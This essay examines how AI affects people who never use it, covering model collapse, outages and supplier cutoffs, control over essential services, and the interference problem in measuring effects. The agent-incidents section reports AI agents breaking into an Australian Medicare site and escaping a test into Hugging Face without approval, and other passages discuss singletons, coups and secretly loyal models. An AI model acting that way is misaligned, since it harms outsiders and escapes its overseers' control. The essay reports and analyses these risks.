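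The sale also makes Ben's data less valuable. If a characteristic of Ana's has a correlation of 0.8 with the same characteristic of Ben's, knowing hers can remove 64 per cent (0.8 squared) of the statistical uncertainty (the variance) about his. The company will then offer Ben less for his data, and he may accept because he has little privacy left to protect. Ana and Ben could both end up selling even if they would have been better off had neither sold. Such inferences can also help people, for example if a hospital uses relatives' records to identify someone who should have a test.

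### When AI makes shared work worse

AI companies train their models on text from websites, news articles and scientific papers, and AI now writes some of that text. A model trained on the output of earlier models can produce less accurate and less varied text, a problem called model collapse. This could harm people who never use AI if they rely on work that others produce with such a model.

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study this with a theoretical model in which people work in pairs. Each person does their share of the work, has AI do it, or does nothing, and both partners benefit equally from the result. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but the quality of AI's work falls as more people use it:

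a = b − mx

Here b is the value of human work, a is the value of AI work, x is the proportion of people using AI, and m is the strength of model collapse. People gradually copy whichever choice brings others the highest payoff.

In one of the paper's examples, b is 4.5, doing the work takes 2 units of effort, and using AI takes 1.5. If everyone works without AI, each person gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to use AI gets 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, because the AI's work is still as good as a human's and takes less effort. Others then start using AI too, and the quality of its work falls.

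If m is 2, people stop switching when half of them use AI and a has fallen to 3.5. Someone who uses AI then saves 0.5 in effort but gets 0.5 less from the worse result, so she has no reason to change. Her partner also gets 0.5 less but saves nothing. Someone who never uses AI is paired with an AI user half the time, so her average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. AI users also average 2.25, which is less than everyone got before AI arrived.

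Baumann and colleagues prove that, in their model, AI makes people worse off on average whenever they would have done the task without it and the population settles into a mixture of human and AI work. This holds even if quality doesn't fall linearly. But AI makes people better off in the model if nobody would otherwise have done the task, as with transcripts of routine meetings. This benefit can shrink if people who get used to AI for routine tasks also start using it for work where it does harm.

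The result depends heavily on m, which the researchers did not measure. If m is 0.4 in the same example, everybody switches to AI and gets 2.6, slightly more than before. Developers could keep m low by removing AI text from their training data, and Baumann and colleagues recommend detecting and labelling it for this purpose. They assume that AI work is never better than human work, which leaves out tasks that AI does better.

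Text and speech from people who don't use AI could also help keep training data varied. Yakura and colleagues warn that this source is no longer fully independent, because chatbots have begun to influence how people talk. But saying "meticulous" more often is a much smaller change than the loss of accuracy that model collapse would involve.

The model treats AI as a single option and doesn't distinguish between suppliers. Several companies that trained on the same websites could cause the same decline, so removing the most popular system might not prevent it.

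## What happens to outsiders when a shared system fails or is withdrawn

When an AI system stops working, it can also affect people who never use it. The best-documented failures of this kind involve other software. In 2024, a faulty update grounded thousands of flights, and a criminal cyberattack left patients across the United States waiting for medicine and treatment.

### The CrowdStrike update

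CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. Early on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update that crashed many Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing input, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

The fault reached airline passengers in four steps:

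1. CrowdStrike sent the update to its customers without first trying it on a small group of them.
2. Airlines' computers installed it automatically and crashed, including some that staff used to check in passengers and assign crews.
3. Airlines that couldn't match crews to aircraft cancelled flights.
4. Passengers missed weddings, funerals and hospital appointments because of a company with which they had no contract.

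CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Somebody often had to restart each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. This small share did so much damage because many of the computers belonged to organisations that run essential services. Suppose 1,000 organisations have 100 computers each. If 1 per cent of the computers crash at random, each organisation loses about one, and staff can share the rest. If the same number crash in just ten organisations, those ten have no working computers.

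Other airlines had the same fault but recovered sooner than Delta. Delta blames CrowdStrike, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's technology and how it handled the recovery. If Delta cancelled a passenger's flight on the fifth day, the airline's choices may therefore be part of the reason. CrowdStrike's influence on her looks large if her situation is compared with a day without the faulty update, but smaller if it is compared with the same crash at a better-prepared airline.

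### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American company UnitedHealth Group, carries payment messages between insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year. When a patient collects a prescription, the pharmacy sends a claim through a company like Change, and the insurer replies with the amount the patient owes. Without that reply, the pharmacist has to charge the full price, guess the patient's share, or ask the patient to come back.

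UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that criminals had used stolen login details on 12 February 2024 to enter a Change system that didn't require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they locked the company's files and demanded a ransom. To stop the attack from spreading, UnitedHealth then chose to disconnect Change from its customers, including pharmacies, probably with good reason.

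UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million but did not begin reconnecting its medical claims network until 18 March, nearly four weeks after the shutdown. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that month, and 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to approve necessary treatment. About 60 per cent expected to need two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change Healthcare was fully working again. These are percentages of hospitals, so they don't show how many patients were affected.

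According to figures Change gave the US Department of Health and Human Services, the criminals also took data about roughly 192.7 million people, more than half the country's population. Most of these people had probably never chosen to deal with Change, because their insurer, doctor or pharmacy had made that choice.

### Why a second supplier may not help

A hospital can protect its patients by keeping a second supplier in reserve, provided the two don't fail together. Engineers call it a common failure when several services fail at once because they depend on the same component.

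Suppose two AI services are each down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the time, or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose both run in the same data centre, and its faults account for half of each service's downtime. Both are then down at least 0.5 per cent of the time, 50 times as often. The full calculation is:

P(both down) = s + (1 − s)u²

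Here s is the probability that the shared data centre is down, and u is the probability that a service fails because of a fault of its own while the data centre is working.

| Share of each service's downtime that comes from the data centre | Both services down | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.06% | 5 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 44 |

Even 5 per cent sharing makes a double failure about six times as likely. With a third service, all three would be down at once for only about half a minute a year if they were independent, but still for about 44 hours if the third used the same data centre.

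Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result for AI agents, systems that take actions rather than only making predictions. Both work at the US Federal Reserve, but the preliminary paper gives only their own views. In their model, adding agents dilutes the mistakes that each makes separately, but not those that come from a foundation model they all share. They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence beforehand, because monitoring can't remove the risk from shared mistakes.

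The paper gives a reason to expect a minimum level of shared risk, but its numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how high that level is. Its claim that only prevention works against irreversible harm also depends on the assumption that a review cannot stop the harmful action in time, but a nurse who checks every dose before giving it might well stop a harmful one.

Services can also fail together without sharing anything. Suppose two services each normally receive 70,000 requests a minute and can handle 100,000. If one fails and all its customers switch to the other, that service receives 140,000 and may fail too.

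### The outages of 3 September 2026

Three leading AI providers had problems within about 80 minutes of one another on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Problems began | Problems ended | Company's explanation |
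|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | About 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 | 8:17, with further errors later | A routing error |

SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers. Anthropic is a customer, and ITPro reported that it agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres. A fault in Memphis could therefore explain why Grok and some Claude models failed at almost the same time. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and others, which would fit with only some of its models failing. Neither SpaceXAI nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed the connection.

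The Memphis fault doesn't explain ChatGPT's problems, according to Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември*, a Bulgarian report that draws on *Wired*. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour after Claude's, but nobody has published evidence that extra traffic caused them, and the outages may have coincided by chance. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and the network company Cloudflare denied having a serious one.

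If the Memphis explanation is right for Claude, a hospital that used Claude and kept Grok in reserve would have depended on one data centre for both, and could easily not have known it. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses can't judge such risks when providers don't explain why their systems failed.

Products from the same company are even less likely to be independent of each other. In another incident, OpenAI traced errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the service it sells to other businesses to a single configuration update. The update disrupted an internal service that all three used, partly to check who was logging in.

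### Counting disruption

By one count, major disruptions to AI services have become more frequent since early 2025. Ookla, which measures internet performance, analysed 471 days of American data from Downdetector, a website where people report faults. It counted a major disruption on any day when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

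The figure of 51 counts each service's days separately, so a date on which two services failed counts twice. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The other three had 12 between them, still double the total for all four a year earlier.

Claude's number may reflect its growth as much as its reliability. It received almost no reports before mid-July 2025, or for about 195 of the 471 days. If those were its quietest days, its median day was only about the 41st quietest of the remaining 276. Ookla therefore compared busy days in 2026 with a day when far fewer people used Claude. If a service's median is 50 reports and growth raises its ordinary daily total to 500, a slightly bad day counts as a major disruption, even if each user is no more likely to have a problem than before.

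Counting major disruptions can understate problems at popular services. ChatGPT had only two major disruptions in the first quarter of 2026, but it accounted for four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. A popular service has a high median number of reports, so many more people must complain before a day counts as a major disruption.

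None of these figures measures harm to non-users. A patient whose test results arrive late sees no error message and has no reason to visit Downdetector. One report from a hospital clerk might stand for hundreds of delayed patients or for none. Companies' status pages don't measure this harm either. BTW Media describes an OpenAI incident that listed 18 components, and points out that nobody can convert that number into a count of affected customers, let alone of the people they serve.

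### How far short outages and manual work limit the harm

Most of these AI failures were brief, so they probably did outsiders little harm. OpenAI (2026) reported an outage of about 30 minutes on 4 March, and the September outages lasted a few hours at most. A letting agency that ranks applications overnight might not have noticed these outages. But some failures last longer. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) records an incident in March that took 9 hours and 46 minutes to resolve, though the error rate was back to normal for part of that time.

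Organisations can also go back to older methods. When the CrowdStrike update disrupted most general practices in England, the National Health Service told staff to use paper records and handwritten prescriptions. American military pharmacies filled prescriptions by hand during the Change Healthcare shutdown. Manual work is usually slower, so people may still be waiting after the system returns.

Suppose a hospital discharges 40 patients an hour and an AI system drafts their paperwork. When the system fails, staff can complete paperwork by hand for only 25 patients an hour, so after a three-hour outage 45 patients are waiting. If the hospital can then process 50 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes another four and a half hours to clear. If the hospital had cut its clerical staff and could handle only 10 patients an hour by hand, 90 patients would be waiting and the backlog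 would take nine hours to clear.

The same outage does more harm as deployers come to rely on a system and lose the ability to work without it. A record of short, mostly harmless failures is therefore a poor guide to how much harm later ones will do. Hospitals and airlines can reduce the harm themselves by practising manual work and checking that a reserve supplier doesn't use the same data centre.

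ITPro and Xinhua do not mention any harm to patients, travellers or other non-users on 3 September. Nobody systematically counts such harm, so this is weak evidence that there was none, but it suggests the outages caused nothing on the scale of the two disasters in 2024.

### When a supplier decides to stop

A supplier can also end access deliberately. Unlike with a fault, customers usually get some warning, but they can't expect the service to come back.

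Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, offered its customers models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX, which also owns SpaceXAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with OpenAI. It also said the decision would most affect the developers who used its models in Cursor.

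Those developers had alternatives. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could also buy access directly from OpenAI and connect it to Cursor. The research firm IDC (2026) noted that this would not replace Cursor's model selection and billing. It also expected Cursor to become more dependent on Anthropic, so losing one supplier would make the next loss more serious.

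The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement adds protections covering how SpaceX and its customers can use the models and their output. OpenAI hasn't explained why it reversed its decision.

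Existing models stayed available throughout, so people who use software written with Cursor probably noticed nothing. But OpenAI had said in August that it would not give Cursor any new models, so developers using Cursor who wanted Astra, OpenAI's latest model, presumably had to get it elsewhere until December. Some may also have spent time preparing for a cutoff that did not happen.

The case is a mild one because Cursor had other suppliers and more than two months' notice. A hospital with one supplier and no trained clerks would be in a much weaker position, even with the same notice. (How to measure that kind of dependence, and which suppliers regulators treat as critical, comes later.)

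AI companies also routinely withdraw old models, even when there is no dispute. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and several related models would stop working for business customers on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Software that still requests one of them after that date will get an error, because OpenAI won't redirect the request to a newer model.

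The replacement that OpenAI recommends for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for text sent to the model and two and a half times as much for text it produces. If a deployer sends a billion tokens (the word fragments that companies charge for) and receives 100 million each month, its monthly bill would rise from $450 to $1,500. If a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, did the job well enough, the deployer could use it instead for $150 a month.

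Versions that customers have adapted with their own data stop working on the same day. If the letting agencies in the imagined city had adapted GPT-5 to rank applications, they would have to replace it, and the new model might rank the nurse fortieth, or first, instead of fourteenth, even though her application had not changed.

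## How far control over essential services could extend

If the letting agencies in the imagined city had to replace the model that ranks applications, renters might wait a few weeks longer for a flat. If the city had no electricity for a few weeks, people would die. Control over one domain, such as lettings or electricity, becomes power over nearly everyone who lives there only under four conditions:

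1. The domain supplies something that people cannot go without for long.
2. Nobody can provide a substitute before reserves run out.
3. The controller can withhold the supply, or aim the shortage at particular people.
4. Governments cannot or will not take control away.

Each condition is a matter of degree. The second comes down to a subtraction:

Days without supply = days needed to arrange a substitute − days that reserves last

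Suppose a town's main haulier loses access to its scheduling software and stops delivering food. If the town's shops and kitchens hold enough food for 9 days and a rival haulier can take over within 6, the town does not run out. But if the rival uses the same software and needs 20 days to learn to work without it, the town has no food for 11 days. Doubling the reserves would cut that to 2 days without changing any company's market share.

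An operator that can cut off service to individual towns can make more believable threats, because carrying them out costs it less. Suppose it earns €1 million a day from each of 1,000 towns. Cutting off all of them would cost it €1 billion a day, so few people would believe the threat. Cutting off one defiant town would cost €1 million a day and frighten people in the other 999.

A government might be unable to intervene even if it has soldiers in the control room, because it may have no engineers who can run the power grid without the AI system. It might also be unwilling, for example because whoever controls the system pays much of the government's tax revenue. If the government itself controls the system, people have to rely on courts, elections or resistance.

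### Share trading, food and electricity

In a hypothetical country, one AI system controls all share trading, another schedules all food deliveries, and a third runs the electricity grid.

| | Share trading | Food logistics | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential? | Indirectly, through pensions and company finance | Yes, within days or weeks | Yes, within hours for some patients |
| Substitute in time? | Trading can usually wait | Stocks, local farms and manual scheduling help for a while | Generators cover some buildings, but nobody can quickly build a second grid |
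| Can the controller target it? | It can block accounts or move prices | It can send lorries elsewhere | It can disconnect districts |
| Can the government intervene? | It can close the exchange and cancel trades | It can requisition lorries and ration food | It can seize control rooms, but needs people who can run them |

The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months in 1914, at the start of the First World War, and daily life in the United States went on. Losing electricity can be much deadlier than a halt in trading. During a winter storm in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, some of them for days. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to cold, though the power cuts did not cause all of them.

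The trading system could still become dangerous if it moved prices in its own favour, because its operator could take wealth from pension funds and use it to buy hauliers and power companies. But shares are legal claims, so a government could block the purchases or cancel the trades that paid for them, whereas physical control of a grid is harder to undo with a legal order.

Control of electricity can also weaken a government's ability to respond, because phones, water pumps, fuel pumps and card payments all need it. The four conditions are therefore not independent. Most grids serve one country or region. A system that controlled one grid would have power over the people there, but neighbouring countries could still send generators and engineers. To have power over nearly everyone on Earth, a system would need to control many grids at once or have an authority that no government could resist.

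### A single authority over the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify.

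A dominant AI system might act so rarely that people hardly noticed it in daily life, perhaps intervening only to guarantee security. People who had never heard of it would live under its power, which makes this the most extreme case of unused power.

Bostrom thinks a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, could form if one group gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Such a group could take over the power grid, or overrule whoever runs it, without first winning a market.

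A singleton could be good for people, for example by ending arms races, which separate states struggle to do because each fears the others will cheat. People in a badly governed country today may be able to emigrate, and better-run countries may overtake it or serve as an example. But under a bad singleton, there would be no independent country to move to or learn from, and none that could overtake it.

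Bostrom thinks a singleton, or single world authority, is more likely than not to emerge eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence for a single world authority. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also notes that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make central control harder.

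### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Voting and boycotts also give people influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. They think it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

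Suppose a state collects €80 billion a year in taxes from workers and €20 billion from other sources. An education cut would save €5 billion but eventually reduce workers' tax payments by a tenth, or €8 billion, so the state would lose money. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the state collects €90 billion from AI companies and only €10 billion from workers. The same cut would still save €5 billion but would reduce tax revenue by only €1 billion, so a government that cared only about revenue would make it.

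Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway, however, has a large income from oil and gas but remains a democracy, with institutions older than its oil industry. Pensioners in many countries also keep political influence after they stop working because they vote. But both cases involve states that rely on human workers, police and soldiers, so they can't show what would happen if AI replaced all of them.

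The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second through competition for scarce resources. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while people's total income only doubles, from 60 to 120. If the price of farmland also rises tenfold, people can afford only a fifth as much land as before, and food that needs a lot of land may become too expensive for many of them.

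The food shortage would come from the general spread of AI rather than from a controller withholding food, so the third condition would not hold, and no AI company would need to be dominant. A government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government's decisions. The argument is strongest on this last point, since companies already lobby governments, and weaker on whether voters would let the process continue until it couldn't be reversed.

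In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different kind of gradual danger. The paper contrasts two ways AI could cause humanity to die out or permanently lose its potential to thrive. On the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI causes one abrupt catastrophe. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

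As a small-scale example of the second path, a food wholesaler might stop keeping paper records one year, close its local warehouse the next, and then dismiss the staff who can schedule deliveries by hand. Years could pass without trouble before a storm disabled the scheduling system for a week and the shops ran out of food. Before the changes, the same outage would have caused a day of late deliveries. This would be a local disaster, not an existential one. For Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to come true, failures would have to spread between systems across the world and leave no region able to help the others recover.

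In Kasirzadeh's account, services eventually break down, whereas in the account by Kulveit and colleagues they may run very well for purposes that have little to do with people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This seems a more serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because AI would have to replace most human work before institutions could do without people. The fragility Kasirzadeh describes could build up with existing AI systems, as long as organisations kept giving up their alternatives.

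### A small group that uses AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how people could deliberately use AI to seize a country. Until now, this has required the help of many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a few people might be enough.

The report describes three main dangers. A head of state or chief executive might replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone with access to a model's training might give it a secret loyalty that survives when other organisations, such as the army, adopt it. A small group might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

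In the imagined electricity system, engineers may refuse a leader's order to disconnect an opposition district. Software that obeys the leader removes that obstacle. Making the software more accurate would not protect the district, because the software would be carrying out the leader's decision. Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards that include rules against using AI to help with coups, checks for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most powerful systems.

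Having several suppliers is less reassuring if an AI model can be secretly loyal to one group. A country could buy the software for its grid, army and police from three companies, but if all three built on one compromised model, the same people might control all of it. To stage a coup this way, the group would have to hide the model's loyalty from testers and also gain control of physical weapons and control rooms. A coup would be much harder if governments kept the weapons and control rooms under human control and left officials free to refuse illegal orders.

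### The reply that institutions will have time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will change society much as electricity and computers did, and that institutions can stay in control of it. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. In their newsletter of the same name, he and Kapoor explain that a new ability has little economic effect until companies turn it into products, other organisations change how they work, and both comply with regulation.

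In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that American economic growth had been about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures support the view that AI had not yet transformed the whole economy, but national averages can hide the employment gap among young workers in exposed jobs. The figures are also little help in predicting the economy of the 2040s.

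Kapoor and Narayanan also write in their newsletter that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months, which is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would produce a singleton. The lead would be decisive only if the company could use it to take control before others caught up. If a company had a six-month lead but needed five years to gain control of power stations and armies, its rivals would catch up long before it finished.

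Slow adoption is a weaker reply to the gradual disempowerment argument, which doesn't depend on speed. If companies replace workers over 40 years, governments have time to adapt, but competition could also weaken their resistance over the same period. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

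Much therefore depends on whether governments use the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, meaning many separate defences across society instead of one barrier around the most powerful models. But they also say "sclerosis in the federal government" makes ordinary policymaking difficult in the United States. If that continues, the fourth condition could hold because a government with the legal power to act fails to prepare.

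The argument about slow adoption concerns jobs and the economy. There is a separate argument about misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In 2026, several AI agents reached external organisations although no one had directed them to attack.

### Agents that reached outsiders in 2026

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament.

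OpenAI told reporters that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's contact with three other government sites had appeared entirely normal. The later documents, however, record that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

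The delay in reporting the breach is more worrying than the known damage:

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
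| 24 September | Australia makes the breach public | 97 |

The prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems hadn't detected it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The 83-day delay did little harm at a statistics website, but if an agent had interfered with food deliveries, shops could have been empty weeks before anyone knew the cause.

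In July, OpenAI agents got out of an internal test and into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had approved this or knew about it at the time, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). Hugging Face replaced the affected login credentials and reported the incident to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also advised users to replace their access tokens, which meant extra work for developers who may never have used an OpenAI product.

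Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* from bzh.life. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions disclosures from two laboratories besides OpenAI. 80,000 Hours regards loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem, but acknowledges that the incidents have not caused significant damage.

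These cases differ from most other effects on non-users because the agents' own actions directly affected outsiders. Nobody at Medicare or Hugging Face had chosen to use the agents for the task. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that agents' mistakes can reach "complete strangers who never agreed to your risk decisions". The operators' choices still mattered, since OpenAI decided what safeguards the internal agent had and how soon to tell Australia.

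These incidents don't amount to dominance, because breaking into an organisation doesn't give an agent lasting power over it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran only on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still shut them down. In Australia, patients didn't depend on the statistics website for treatment, the agent withheld nothing from them, and the government could repair the site and arrange to move its data elsewhere.

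An agent can do serious harm without being dominant. The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare did not dominate any market, but their attack left patients waiting for medicine. An agent that disabled a power station for a day would also do serious harm, whether or not it was dominant.

The incidents give some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's view. Institutions regained control, and Australia set up a taskforce to review how it handles such cases. But Australia could act only after OpenAI told it what had happened. A laboratory that wanted to hide a breach, or hadn't noticed one, would have left the government with much less time to respond.

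### Communities that live apart

Some people would escape most of these dangers. The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, reject contact with outsiders and get their own food. They do not apply for loans, pay rent or rely on India's power stations. The first condition fails for them because no outside system supplies anything they need.

Living far from cities does not by itself protect people from disruptions to essential services. Suppose an Arctic town receives its fuel by ship every August and stores enough for the year. If the shipping company's software failed for three weeks in December, the town would be unaffected. The same failure in August could delay the ship until the sea froze, and the town would have to fly in fuel at great expense or move people out. A city suburb with daily deliveries would suffer sooner but could recover within days.

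Even the Sentinelese share an atmosphere and an ocean with everyone else. Smoke from a large nuclear war could reduce sunlight across the world and harm the plants and animals they eat. An AI system that made such a war more likely would put them in greater danger, and a singleton that prevented war would protect them. Warmer seas could also affect their fishing, but AI would account for only part of the warming, and any one company's system for even less.

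Land use could affect isolated people much more directly. Loggers, miners and ranchers have driven isolated groups in the Amazon from their land. If AI companies or their suppliers needed more minerals, energy or space, the pressure on such groups could increase. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition for such resources to be one way people lose out.

The Sentinelese also show that a state can protect people it doesn't need, contrary to the simplest version of that argument. They pay no taxes, do no work for the Indian state and don't vote, yet Indian law forbids outsiders to visit their island. But other Indian citizens support that law, officials enforce it, and nobody has yet found anything on the island valuable enough to create strong pressure to abandon it.

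## How influence on non-users is measured

AI's influence on people who don't use it is hard to measure because most of them live among people who do. Comparing users with non-users works only if non-users' lives are what they would have been without the system. AI has probably affected the Sentinelese less than almost anyone else, but they would make a poor comparison group for renters in a city, because their lives differ in nearly every other way.

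### When non-users are affected too

Suppose 100 people in a town are looking for work and employers have 40 vacancies, so 40 per cent of them find jobs. Now suppose half of the 100 use an AI system to write their applications, and 50 per cent of users and 30 per cent of non-users find work. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the system raises a person's chances by 20 percentage points. But employers still fill only 40 jobs, so the system has raised users' chances by 10 points and lowered non-users' chances by 10.

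Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment (here, using the system) changes another person's outcome. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, note that researchers usually assume there is none, although it obviously occurs with infectious diseases, where one person's vaccination can protect someone else.

Interference can also hide an effect. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* gives the example of a company that tests a new way of ranking a news feed on a random group of people. If those people start sharing more posts, their friends with the old ranking will see more posts and may share more too. The two groups could then look similar, even though the new ranking has changed both.

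### Four effects

Hudgens and Halloran replaced the single comparison with four, which depend on how many other people are treated as well as on whether a given person is. Suppose researchers choose two similar cities with 1,000 job seekers each. They randomly select 80 per cent of the job seekers in one city to use an AI system, and 20 per cent in the other. These are the shares who find work within three months:

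| | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| City where 80% use the system | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| City where 20% use the system | 48% | 38% | 40% |

Let U be the rate for users, N the rate for non-users and A the average for everyone, with the share of people using the system in brackets. The four effects are:

| Effect | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | U(80) − N(80) | 50 − 30 = +20 points |
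| Indirect | N(80) − N(20) | 30 − 38 = −8 points |
| Total | U(80) − N(20) | 50 − 38 = +12 points |
| Overall | A(80) − A(20) | 46 − 40 = +6 points |

The direct effect is the gap between users and non-users in the same city. If use in the city rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the indirect effect is the change for people who don't use the system before or after the rise, so it matters most for non-users. The total effect is the change for someone who becomes a user during the rise, and it equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. The overall effect is the change for the average person.

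A researcher who looked only at the city with many users would find the 20-point gap. Since 600 more people use the system there than in the other city, she might credit the system with 120 extra jobs. The true difference between the cities is 60 jobs, and 16 fewer of the 200 remaining non-users have found work.

The gap between users and non-users also varies, from 10 points in the city with few users to 20 points in the city with many. Users do only 2 points better where the system is common, so the other 8 points of the increase come from non-users doing worse. A company that advertised the 20-point gap as the benefit of its product would be counting harm to non-users as part of that benefit.

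The indirect effect in this example compares heavy use with light use. If the 20 per cent who use the system in the second city have already taken some jobs from non-users there, those non-users are worse off than they would be with no AI, and 8 points understates the full loss to non-users in the heavy-use city.

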